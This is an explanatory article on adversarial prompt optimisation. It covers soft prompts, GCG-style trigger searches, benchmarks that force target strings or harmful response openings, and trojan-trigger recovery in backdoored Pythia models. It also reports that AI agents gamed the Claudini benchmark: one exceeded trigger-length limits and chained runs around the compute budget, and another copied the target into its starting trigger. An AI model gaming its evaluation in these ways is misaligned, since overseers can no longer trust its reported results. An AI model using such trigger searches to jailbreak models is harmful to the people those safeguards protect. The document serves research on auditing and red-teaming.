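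Prompt tuning is simpler because it trains vectors only at the input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested it on T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion weights. At the largest size, a prompt of 100 vectors matched fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results. Smaller models mostly needed longer prompts, and they did better when the vectors started as the embeddings of real words instead of random numbers.

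Prompt tuning is the version that corresponds to a trigger, because it changes nothing except the input. A soft prompt of $k$ vectors with $d$ numbers each is a matrix $P$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. If $E$ turns text into embeddings, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are again the fixed text on either side, the objective is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}} L(P), \qquad L(P) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_i \mid E(a_i) \oplus P \oplus E(b_i)\big)$$

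This is the same token-forcing loss that GCG minimises, averaged over the contexts. Only the search space differs, since the rows of $P$ can be any vectors at all. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $P$ and moves a little way against it:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha \nabla_P L(P)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is usually called the learning rate. Researchers often modify the basic rule. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) compared five versions and found that the most stable one used only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number in $P$ moves by $\alpha$ at each step.

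Soft prompt tuning is much easier than searching over tokens. Its steps can be short enough for the gradient to predict the change in loss well, unlike the long jumps between tokens that make HotFlip's estimate unreliable. Each step also updates all $k$ vectors at once, so there are no candidates to test. A 500-step GCG run computes 256,000 candidate losses, while 500 steps of soft prompt tuning take 500 forward and 500 backward passes per context.

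The search can still go wrong because an exact gradient gives the best direction only for a very small step and no information about better regions farther away. Li and Liang found that training a prefix directly was very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting point. They got steadier results by using an extra neural network to compute the prefix from a smaller matrix, then discarding the network after training.

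### One target or many contexts

With $N = 1$, the search fits a soft prompt to one target in one context. With many contexts, the experimenter can also test the vectors on contexts not used in training. Schwinn and colleagues call these two kinds of soft prompt "individual" and "universal". Universal soft prompts can support much stronger conclusions about the model.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model has learned the capitals of small countries. Training a soft prompt to produce the single answer "Funafuti" would not show this, because the vectors could make the model write that word whether or not it associates the word with Tuvalu. Training a soft prompt on 100 countries and testing it on 50 others gives better evidence. The vectors were never trained on those 50 capitals and so cannot contain them, which means correct answers must come from what the model had already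 learned.

Testing a soft prompt in new contexts can reveal a tendency the model already had only if those contexts require new outputs. If the target is always "Seven lanterns voted for marmalade", success shows that the vectors reliably make the model produce that sentence, but not that the model had any tendency to produce it without them.

Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested them on six other sets of questions whose answers were not in the training data. The soft prompts beat fine-tuning on four of the six sets. On questions from school textbooks, they scored 66.8 out of 100, while fine-tuning scored 54.3.

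Even so, Lester and colleagues often found that the tokens nearest to the trained vectors on classification tasks included the names of the possible answers. They suspect that the prompt stores these names as a reference for the model. The names could help the model stick to permitted answers, but they can't identify the right answer to a new question.

### How much a soft prompt can carry

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, so a 20-token trigger carries about 340. If each vector has 4,096 numbers and the computer stores each number in 16 bits, 20 vectors hold

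$$20 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bits}$$

or nearly 4,000 times as much.

That figure is an upper limit on what the model can use, because reaching it would require the model to respond differently to every possible setting of the bits. In practice, a tiny change to one number usually doesn't change the output. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can recover from a single vector. They put a trainable vector in front of a passage and trained the vector until the model could reproduce the passage. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from a book with at least 99% accuracy.

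The model could have guessed many of those tokens without help, so they also calculated how many bits the vector removed from the passage's total loss. The average was about 4,900 bits, or 7% of the 65,536 that the vector could store. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and sixteen of them let the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens.

The 99% figure somewhat overstates accuracy because the model was given the correct preceding text at every position. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model generate the passage on its own. The few errors tended to fall on the first or second token, and the text after them diverged from the target. For 1,568-token passages on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy dropped from 99.96% to 40%. They then lengthened the target one token at a time, requiring perfect reproduction at each stage. A single vector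 could still encode 1,438 tokens on average, which confirms that its capacity is high.

The number of tokens a vector can hold depends heavily on the model that processes it. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers, briefly retrained them, and repeated the test. A vector could hold 119 tokens with one layer of Qwen3-8B, 625 with eight layers, and 774 with all 36.

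The most important result for elicitation comes from random text. Kuratov and colleagues replaced the book passages with words drawn at random from a large word list, and a single vector could still make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 792 tokens of this text. No model has learned these sequences, so the information must have come from the vector.

Raising a rare output's probability from one in a billion to near certainty takes about 30 bits, because $2^{30}$ is roughly a billion. One vector supplied more than 150 times that amount. Kuratov and colleagues also found that a vector could make a model reproduce a passage perfectly whenever the passage's total loss without the vector was below a limit specific to the model. This held for both books and random words. These results suggest that a soft prompt should be able to force almost any short string, so success with one target string is almost no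 evidence that the model was inclined to produce it.

A 20-token trigger is also long enough to contain a short target output, but people can read the trigger and set rules for it. Jones and colleagues, for instance, banned prompts that shared tokens with the output. Soft prompts have no equally simple rule, because a soft prompt can encode a sentence even when none of its vectors is close to the embeddings of that sentence's words.

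A soft prompt that forces one string can also disrupt the model's other behaviour. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors to make the model reproduce the opening of questions from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. When they put each vector in front of the full question, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 41%. On another test, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell to almost zero, while a random vector did little harm.

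Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The early processing that let the model reproduce the text therefore also interfered with other tasks. The model's behaviour with the vector present may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary input.

### The projection gap

The obvious way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. The resulting loss in performance is the projection gap. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PEZ, reports that this replacement "strongly degrades performance", even when the soft prompt is well trained.

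Replacing a trained vector with the nearest token's embedding can raise the loss more than choosing a more distant token would. Suppose each embedding is a single number, there are two tokens, at 0 and 1, and gradient descent finds a loss of 0.1 at 0.4. The nearest token is at 0, but the loss there could be 6 while the loss at 1 is 2. Distance is a poor guide to how the model will respond. The problem is worse with 20 vectors, because the conversion changes all of them at once and each was trained to work with the exact values of the other 19.

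Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and good soft prompts are scattered widely through that space. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors for the same text from the same starting point, changing only the learning rate. The resulting solutions were equally good but far apart, and they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Most places where gradient descent might stop are far from any token that has the same effect.

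The tokens nearest to a trained vector can still look meaningful. Lester and colleagues found that the five nearest often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". When the task included many science questions, words like "science" and "technology" often appeared among the nearest tokens. The sequences as a whole made little sense, though, so these words may not be a reliable guide to what the prompt means.

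Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this reading is unsafe. They chose a text $t$ in advance and trained a soft prompt to do a task while staying close to the embeddings of that text:

$$\min_P \; L(P) + \frac{\gamma}{k}\,\lVert P - E(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the task, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the second term pulls the vectors towards the chosen text. The experiments covered five classification tasks on a version of GPT-2, with 62 texts unrelated to the tasks. One text was a line of code that keeps a number within a given range. A soft prompt whose nearest tokens spelled out that code sorted film reviews into five grades of sentiment about as well as an unrestricted soft prompt.

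On average, the nearest tokens matched the chosen text almost word for word, and accuracy was about 2% lower than without the restriction. This drop was smaller in larger models. Soft prompts whose nearest tokens spelled out a correct description of the task did no better than those whose nearest tokens spelled out irrelevant text.

These experiments scored the vectors, not the words, so they don't directly measure the projection gap. But they show that the words nearest to a soft prompt can carry no information about what it does. Khashabi and colleagues used the same texts for all five tasks, so one text could be the nearest match for five soft prompts that each perform a different task, though the text itself could hardly perform all five.

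Their explanation is partly geometric. For each token, infinitely many vectors lie closer to it than to any other token, and converting any of them to text gives that token. The model's many layers can turn small differences between these vectors into large differences in the output.

### Limits on the vectors and entropy penalties

One remedy, used by Chacko and colleagues, is to pull each vector towards the average token embedding. That average is close to zero in the models they studied, so the pull works much like a limit on each vector's length, or norm. It more than doubled the success rate after conversion to tokens on all five models they tested, compared with soft prompts trained without it. Chacko and colleagues also clipped large gradients and varied the learning rate during the search, so the pull may not explain the whole improvement.

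Even then, roughly a third or more of the searches failed on every model. A norm limit removes the vectors farthest from any token, but almost none of the remaining vectors are token embeddings. Khashabi and colleagues' results suggest that keeping vectors close to particular tokens isn't enough either, since a vector can convert to the intended token and still have a very different effect from that token.

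An entropy penalty goes further. It applies to searches over token mixtures, such as PGD. If $p_{i,v}$ is the weight on token $v$ at position $i$, the search adds a multiple of

$$\Omega = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{v} p_{i,v} \log p_{i,v}$$

to the loss. This is zero only if every position has all its weight on one token. Experimenters usually start with a small penalty and increase it, so that the search can move freely at first and has to settle on real tokens by the end. If it does settle, the final conversion changes almost nothing. The difficulty has moved into the search itself, which may have to give up a good mixture for a much worse set of tokens.

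Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested reward models that score the steps of mathematical solutions. They used both free vectors and penalised mixtures to look for additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one free vector raised the average score substantially, whereas they needed 50 to 100 real tokens. The 100-token sequence also raised the average score on new problems, from 0.31 to 0.92.

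The same search did much less on larger models. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, it raised the best average score only from 0.29 to 0.35. On a third model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score with 100 optimised tokens was 0.44, down from 0.66 with none. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that this model resists optimisation. They note that its overall score is the lowest score of any step, and that raising one step's score can lower another's. But a search that got stuck could have given the same result.

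Other ways of sharpening mixtures have also had uneven results. The version in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) matched GCG on a 7-billion-parameter model but never succeeded on a 12-billion-parameter model from another family.

### Whether soft prompts give an upper bound on text

Soft prompts are less restricted than text, so it seems that text could never outperform them. Li and Liang made this argument in 2021 about an experiment in which they trained vectors at the input only, as in prompt tuning. They said that the result "upper bounds the performance of discrete prompt optimization".

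The argument is correct for the best attainable loss. Every sequence of $k$ tokens corresponds to a matrix of $k$ embeddings, and that matrix is one of the options open to a soft prompt of the same length. Adding options can't make the best one worse, so

$$\inf_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}} L(P) \;\le\; \min_{t \in V^k} L(E(t))$$

where $V^k$ is the set of all $k$-token triggers and "inf" means the lowest value that the loss can reach or approach. Both sides must use the same length, position, contexts and loss. Ten vectors give no guaranteed bound on what a 100-token trigger can do.

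Li and Liang's measured score is a different quantity, because it comes from one training run that may have stopped well short of the best soft prompt. Tarasov and colleagues found clear evidence that this happens. Instead of training a vector $e$ directly, they wrote it as

$$e = Wz + b$$

and trained $W$, $z$ and $b$ together, with $z$ much shorter than $e$. Since $b$ can be any vector, $e$ can too, so the best attainable loss is exactly the same as before. Yet the average number of tokens that one vector could reproduce rose from 335 to 957 on SmolLM2-1.7B and from 214 to 697 on Gemma 3 4B. Ordinary gradient descent had been missing much better solutions that were available all along.

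Lester and colleagues had a more basic failure with the original versions of T5, which were trained to fill marked gaps in text. For many tasks, soft prompts never got the three middle-sized models to output a permitted answer, so they scored zero, while the smallest model did better. Repeating the prompt training gave much the same results. After the models had some extra training on ordinary text, soft prompts worked at every size.

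The bound also applies to one score at a time. A soft prompt with the lowest training loss may do worse than a text prompt on new contexts or on another measure. Li and Liang found that lengthening the prefix beyond a certain point kept reducing the training loss but made results on new examples slightly worse.

Wen and colleagues found a larger reversal with images. They optimised prompts to match a picture according to CLIP, a model that scores how well text and images fit together, then gave the prompts to an image generator that used the same text encoder. Across four collections of images, pictures generated from PEZ's eight-token text prompts had similarity scores between 0.60 and 0.71, compared with 0.41 to 0.55 for soft prompts of the same length.

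No text trigger can have a lower loss than the best soft prompt, but this bound is usually uninformative for a single target string. If one vector can make a model output hundreds of random tokens, the best soft prompt for a short sentence will have a loss close to zero, and a negative log-probability can't go below zero anyway. The bound is more informative when the same prompt has to work in many contexts with different outputs, because the lowest possible loss may then be well above zero.

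A soft prompt search will at least match a known trigger if it starts from the trigger's embeddings and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss seen during the run. Without that step, if GCG finds a trigger with a lower loss than a soft prompt of the same length in the same contexts, the soft prompt search has missed a better solution, the trigger's own embeddings. If only the soft prompt elicits the behaviour, there may be no text that does the same, or the token search may have been too weak to find one.

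## Benchmarks that give every optimiser the same computing budget

Two benchmarks from 2026 ran many published search methods under shared conditions. In *Claudini*, each method had to make a model output a string of random tokens. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, it had to make a model open its response with a natural sentence. Gradient-guided search over tokens performed best in both, but their results differ on how much the gradient contributes.

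Both set the budget in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. For a model with $N$ weights, not counting embeddings, and $n$ tokens of input and output together, *Claudini* uses the approximations

$$\text{forward pass} = 2Nn, \qquad \text{backward pass} = 4Nn$$

For a model with 7 billion weights, a 15-token trigger and a 10-token target, one forward pass takes $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, so a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs allows about 286,000 forward passes. A GCG step with 512 candidates and one gradient takes as much computation as 515 forward passes, so the budget allows about 555 steps. A continuous relaxation that tests no candidates uses the equivalent of three forward passes per step, which allows about 95,000 steps.

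The gradient accounts for less than 1% of GCG's compute. A gradient-free method therefore saves almost nothing, and it can match GCG only if its candidates are nearly as good or if it evaluates fewer of them per step.

### Forcing ten random tokens

In *Claudini*, each run gets $10^{17}$ FLOPs to find a 15-token trigger that forces the model to output ten random tokens, with no question or instruction beside the trigger. The targets are random so that no method can benefit from their meaning. *Claudini* also removes the parts of methods that only make sense for jailbreaks, such as judges and refusal penalties, and warns that a method can rank low here and still be good at its original task.

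The table shows average losses for some of the 33 published methods, run at their default settings on targets that the researchers had not used for development. The averages cover five models, and the table also lists results for two of these models separately.

| Method | Average loss | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Probability of the whole string at the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, LSGM only | 3.23 | 4.05 | 2.15 | $10^{-14}$ |
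| GCG | 4.43 | 7.62 | 1.78 | $10^{-19}$ |
| PGD | 4.44 | 7.12 | 1.88 | $10^{-19}$ |
| ADC | 4.47 | 8.62 | 0.27 | $10^{-19}$ |
| ARCA | 7.11 | 12.26 | 1.28 | $10^{-31}$ |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 11.67 | 6.47 | $10^{-40}$ |
| GBDA | 11.01 | 11.17 | 7.08 | $10^{-48}$ |
| PEZ | 11.21 | 11.98 | 3.66 | $10^{-49}$ |
| BEAST | 13.58 | 12.74 | 14.91 | $10^{-59}$ |

The last column assumes that the loss is an average per token. The paper's formula sums the loss over the target, but its pseudocode takes the mean, and only a mean fits the numbers. If BEAST's 13.58 were a sum over ten tokens, the model would give each random token a probability of about 26%, which isn't credible for a method near the bottom of the ranking. A model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8 per token. GBDA and PEZ did only slightly better, and BEAST did worse.

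GCG's average of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% per token. For the whole string it is

$$e^{-10 \times 4.43} = e^{-44.3} \approx 6 \times 10^{-20}$$

or about one in 17 quintillion. The search had made real progress, since an even spread would give the string a probability of $10^{-51}$, but it had not forced the target. To guarantee the string under greedy decoding, the average loss would have to be below 0.07. Greedy decoding can succeed at a higher loss, but that is very unlikely when tokens typically have a probability near 1%. The best published method did not force the target on average either. The benchmark ranks methods mostly by how far they got on a task that they failed.

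The ranking also varies considerably between models. ADC and GCG have almost the same average loss, but ADC was far ahead on Gemma-2-2B, where its loss corresponds to a probability of about 7% for the whole string. ARCA came second among the published methods on that model but did no better than a uniform distribution on Qwen-2.5-7B. Losses for a single method and model typically varied by one or two points between runs, so small gaps, such as the one between the leader and TAO (3.26), are not meaningful.

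Some methods in the table differ in only one part, so comparing them helps show what that part contributes. I-GCG combines LSGM's rescaled gradients with LILA's extra loss. LSGM alone scored 3.23, the two together 3.43, and LILA alone 4.92, which is worse than plain GCG. LSGM seems to be the part that helps. GCG's large lead over AutoPrompt agrees with what Zou and colleagues found when they let each step consider every position.

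### Tuned and untuned baselines

Default settings may suit one task but not another. To see how much this matters, the researchers tuned each of 25 methods over 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B, using Optuna, which picks new settings based on earlier trials. They then ran the 12 most successful configurations on new targets and on all five models.

| Method | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
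| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG, LSGM only | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

Tuning alone made GCG perform as well as the best untuned method. The gain of 1.17 per token makes a ten-token string about 120,000 times as likely. A paper that tunes its own method and runs GCG at its defaults could therefore report a big improvement even if its algorithm is no better. *Claudini* raises the same problem and asks researchers to tune both methods. I-GCG and MAC still lead when every method is tuned, so their advantage over GCG probably isn't due to settings alone.

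Tuning helped ADC only on Qwen-2.5-7B, the model used for tuning, where its loss on new targets fell from 8.62 to 5.24. Its loss rose on the other four models, for example from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B, so the new settings suited Qwen-2.5-7B rather than the task in general. Tuning made TAO slightly worse even on Qwen-2.5-7B, so its settings had overfitted to the training targets. I-GCG overfitted to a lesser degree, with a loss of 1.41 on the training targets and 2.24 on new ones for its best configuration.

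### Optimisers written by AI agents

An AI agent can change the algorithm as well as its settings. An earlier version of *Claudini* used only Claude Code, and the researchers later added three other agents. Each agent could read the code and results of the published methods. It wrote a new method, ran it under the fixed budget, looked at the loss and tried again, for about 100 rounds.

The two best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. An average of 1.85 still gives the whole string a probability of only about one in 100 million, but results varied widely between models. On Llama-3-8B, which the agent had never worked on, one of the two methods reached 0.40, while no published method got below 2.01 even after tuning. On Llama-2-7B, both did about the same as GCG with default settings or slightly worse, and on Gemma-2-2B the original ADC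 beat both.

The comparison with Optuna was not quite even, because Optuna tuned on one model, while the agent moved on to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled, which could have made its methods more general. This probably explains little of the gap, since a version the agent wrote during its first 19 experiments, all on Qwen-2.5-7B, already averaged 1.88. Most of the improvement came from combining ADC with LSGM. An agent running Kimi K2.6 independently found the same combination and did about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B.

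The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. Opus 4.6's best training loss was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 1.06 and 6.03. The fixed budget covers a single run of a finished method and excludes the work of inventing and tuning it.

Agents also found ways around the budget. In a run on a different task, Claude began lengthening the trigger beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds. It then started each run from the best trigger of the previous one. Each run stayed within its budget, but the final trigger relied on the combined computing of all the runs in the chain. The training loss fell to 0.03, but this didn't help on new cases.

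### The copied target

Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found the shortcut of putting the target into the starting trigger. On new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, this method had an average loss of 0.04 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 67% for the whole string. Opus 4.6's best method had a loss of 0.26 on the same model, and GPT-5.5's best version without the shortcut had a loss of 2.10.

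The shortcut was within the rules on trigger length and computing. It shows that a good trigger existed near an obvious starting point, and that searches starting from random triggers repeatedly failed to find it. A high loss in this benchmark is therefore evidence of a weak search.

Ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 contain about 170 bits of information, which the model cannot guess. The trigger can hold about 255 bits and has to supply nearly all of those 170. Any trigger that works reliably must therefore in effect encode the target, so the benchmark rewards encodings, the simplest of which is a plain copy. The researchers also valued random strings for being incompressible, but copying requires no compression.

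An auditor looking for a rare behaviour usually hopes to find a short input that triggers something the model has learned and that the input doesn't spell out. Jones and colleagues' rule that the trigger and output may not share tokens would block literal copying here, but not a trigger that conveys the same tokens in another form, such as different spellings.

### Ranking optimisers on natural response openings

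Ben-Tov and Sharif used targets that a model might plausibly write. They took 15 harmful instructions from a public test set and searched for a 20-token trigger that, placed after the instruction, would make the model begin its reply with a given affirmative sentence. They ran 14 optimisers on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, from three random starting points per instruction, which gives 180 tasks for each optimiser. The limit of $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs is roughly what a standard GCG run uses on these models.

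For each task, the benchmark ranks the 14 optimisers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached, then averages each optimiser's ranks across tasks. An optimiser that comes second, fifth and second on three tasks has a mean rank of 3. Using ranks keeps a few very hard tasks from dominating the result, but it discards the size of the differences, so losing every task by 0.01 counts the same as losing every task by 5.

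PAL had a mean rank of about 3, MAC about 3.5, GCG about 4.5 and RAL about 5. RAL is the version of PAL that uses random numbers in place of gradients. GBDA, PEZ and the beam searches were well behind. HotFlip, which never checks the actual loss of a swap, came last by a wide margin.

To decide which gaps might be chance, they used the Nemenyi test, which gives a single threshold for all pairs called the critical difference:

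$$CD = q \sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{6T}}$$

Here $K = 14$ is the number of optimisers, $T = 180$ is the number of tasks, and $q \approx 3.35$ is a constant for 14 methods at the 5% significance level. The result is 1.48. PAL's lead over GCG is just large enough to be significant, but MAC's is not.

Even PAL's lead is less secure than this suggests, because the formula treats the 180 tasks as independent, although each instruction appears 12 times, across four models and three starting points. If each pair of instruction and model counted once, $T$ would be 60 and the threshold about 2.6, well above PAL's lead. The order gets some support from a second experiment, in which Ben-Tov and Sharif used the same optimisers to make a passage rank highly in a search engine's results. PAL, MAC and GCG again came first, second and third, but the gaps between them were too small to be significant.

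PAL may also be ahead because it tests fewer candidates per step. It tests 128, MAC 256 and GCG 512, so PAL gets almost four times as many steps as GCG from the same budget. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues designed it, in *PAL* (2024), to use gradients from a second model, which the attacker can first fine-tune on the target model's outputs. This works well only if the two models' losses are similar. Ben-Tov and Sharif had the target model's own gradients, so they used the target model in both roles, which makes PAL close to GCG with different sampling. All the optimisers ran at settings from their original papers or close to them, and nobody tuned them for this task. GCG with 128 candidates might close much of the gap. The agents' designs in *Claudini* don't settle whether fewer candidates are better, since one of the best used 80 per step and another started with 768.

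Optimisers that reached a lower loss also tended to be more successful. A separate model scored how harmful the responses were, and the ranking of optimisers by this score had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by loss, where 1 would mean an identical order. When optimisers were ranked instead by the overlap between the target sentence and the text that the attacked model wrote, the correlation was 0.96. Both correlations compare 14 averages, and they are high partly because of the wide gap between the weakest optimisers and the rest. They are good evidence that loss separates strong optimisers from weak ones on this task, but they provide little evidence about whether PAL is better than MAC.

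The size of the budget affects the ranking of optimisers less than one might expect. The ranking at $10^{17}$ FLOPs had a correlation of 0.98 with the final ranking, and the one at $10^{16}$ had a correlation of 0.58. Beam searches look better on small budgets because they find a fairly low loss quickly and then stop improving. Some finished after using less than a tenth of the budget.

A time limit would have made the results depend on how fast each optimiser's code was. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own implementation of GCG with a popular one, nanoGCG, running both for the same number of steps on Gemma-3-12B. The final losses were practically equal, at 0.60 and 0.63, but the runs took about 60 and 149 minutes, so nanoGCG would have done worse under a time limit despite using the same algorithm.

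### Why a gradient-free method keeps up in only one benchmark

RAL's mean rank is statistically indistinguishable from GCG's. But on random targets, the gradient-free methods had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, compared with 4.43 for GCG. All but one of them did worse than a uniform distribution over the vocabulary would.

*Claudini* didn't include RAL, which could be better than the gradient-free methods it did include. That could explain only part of the disagreement, because one random search method appears in both benchmarks, and it finished ahead of GBDA and PEZ on natural openings but behind both on random tokens. The disagreement also extends to gradient methods. GCG++, a gradient method from the same paper as PAL, scored 6.83 on random targets, clearly worse than GCG.

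The difference in targets is probably the main cause. In a natural sentence, the first few words make the rest more likely, and the instruction in the prompt already points towards the topic, so many different token swaps can lower the loss. Random tokens have neither advantage, so the optimiser has to force each one separately. GCG reached a loss of about 0.6 on natural openings with Gemma-3-12B, while its average losses on random strings ranged from 1.8 to 7.6 depending on the model.

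In an invented example where RAL tests 32 swaps per step, a budget of 10,000 forward passes would allow 312 steps for RAL but only 19 for GCG.

- Suppose that 5% of all swaps lower the loss, and half of those on GCG's shortlist do. RAL finds an improvement in about 250 of its steps and GCG in all 19. GCG's improvements are larger, because each is the best of 512, but RAL has many more of them.
- Suppose instead that one swap in 10,000 lowers the loss, and one in 200 on the shortlist. RAL now finds about one improvement and GCG about 18.

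Gradients help most when useful token swaps are rare. Even then, they only need to produce a decent shortlist of candidates, which is consistent with Ciosek and colleagues' results using predicted gradients.

*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) provides the best outside evidence that random search can handle natural targets. It used a simple random search that works through the trigger one position at a time, tries five random tokens there and keeps the best if it lowers the loss. The targets were natural openings of harmful responses, and the prompt contained no request. With 100-token triggers and 100,000 evaluations, the average loss fell close to zero on all four models tested, three of which came from the same 7-billion-parameter families that *Claudini* used to develop its methods. By the formula above, each run used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, not far from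 the budgets in the two benchmarks.

But their triggers were nearly seven times as long as those in *Claudini*, and a longer trigger gives a search more ways to lower the loss. They also didn't run GCG or any random targets for comparison. Their searches needed many more evaluations than published attacks that leave the request in the prompt, which supports the idea that context makes the search easier. But those attacks also used elaborate prompt templates, so the missing request may not account for all the difference.

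The larger budget is unlikely to explain RAL's success, because RAL also beat the beam searches at the smaller budgets Ben-Tov and Sharif examined. They also banned tokens with non-ASCII characters, which shrinks the space a random search has to cover, and used newer models and slightly longer triggers. The effects of these differences haven't been tested. To settle the question, someone would have to run RAL and GCG on both kinds of target with the same models, trigger length and allowed tokens.

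### Exact strings and rare behaviour

Both benchmarks start with a string the experimenters have already written and rank methods by how close they get to it. The rankings may not hold for behaviour with no fixed wording, where the search depends on a judge.

A model may also produce the string without showing the behaviour. Rando and Vaiter point out that a model can write the whole opening of a harmful answer and then refuse to continue. A random string doesn't represent any behaviour, however improbable it is.

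Neither benchmark gives credit for plausible inputs. The triggers that Rando and Vaiter found had far higher perplexity than ordinary conversations, so a user would hardly ever type one. A method such as BEAST accepts a higher loss in exchange for more natural text, but these rankings reflect only the higher loss.

Rando and Vaiter interpret their triggers as "natural backdoors" that training left in the models, but the evidence for this is weak. A 100-token trigger can hold about 1,700 bits, while 340 bits are enough to specify any 20-token string. Such a trigger could therefore force an opening even if training had left no particular weakness there. Evidence that these openings are easier to force than other sentences of the same length and probability would support their interpretation.

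Neither benchmark includes soft prompts, and adding them would not be very informative. In Kuratov and colleagues' tests, one vector was enough to elicit hundreds of random words, so a soft prompt of 15 vectors would almost certainly reach a loss near zero on ten random tokens. It would rank first without producing any text that a person could type.

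## Tests with planted triggers and known prompts

A failed search could mean that the optimiser was too weak or that there was nothing to find. Experimenters can rule out the second explanation by making sure in advance that a working input exists. One way is to plant a trigger by training a model to give a chosen output whenever the trigger appears. Another is to record a model's responses to an ordinary prompt, then search for a different prompt that produces them. Researchers have also tested whether investigator models, which are language models trained to write eliciting prompts, can recover the known opening of a web text. Since a working input exists in all these tests, any search that finds nothing has missed one, and experimenters can measure how often this happens.

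A search can succeed by finding any input that elicits the behaviour or by finding the specific one that the experimenters chose, which turns out to be far harder.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Security researchers call a planted behaviour a "trojan" or "backdoor". Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe a contest they entered and partly won. The organisers took two open models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, and fine-tuned each to answer each of 1,000 trigger sentences with one of 100 malicious strings, ten triggers per string. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Participants received the weights from before and after fine-tuning, all 100 target strings, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

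The contest used two scores, recall and a forcing score. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) defines both using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. For recall, the organisers compared each planted trigger with the closest one a team had submitted, and averaged the results. For the forcing score, they ran the model on the submitted triggers with greedy decoding and compared its output with the target. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table gives results for the smaller model.

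| Method | Recall | Forcing score |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Wallace and colleagues' search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | – |

The winning team elicited every target on its own machines, but its official score was slightly lower because of rounding differences. Nobody found the planted triggers. A recall of 0.167 is no better than that of random sentences, which share a few common word sequences with the real triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this gap between eliciting targets and recovering triggers that existing reconstruction methods may be unsuitable for auditing.

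Forcing is easier partly because so many inputs can do it. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives roughly $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. If only one in $10^{30}$ of them forced a given target, about $10^{64}$ would still work, whereas only ten triggers per target count towards recall. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary algorithms without gradients could find inputs that forced the targets.

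Minimising the loss also does not favour the planted triggers. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from known planted triggers, it stayed there in only about a third of cases and otherwise moved to a string with a lower loss. Fifty steps of GCG typically cut the loss at a planted trigger by 30%. On the organisers' earlier practice models, only 5.5% of planted triggers were local optima and the cut was 70%. A better optimiser would not have improved recall much, because most planted triggers were not where the loss was lowest. The team tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

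### What raised GCG's forcing score

The two GCG rows in the table differ by a factor of more than ten. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard GCG and PEZ, which probably explains why the public code did so badly. The winning team tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17.

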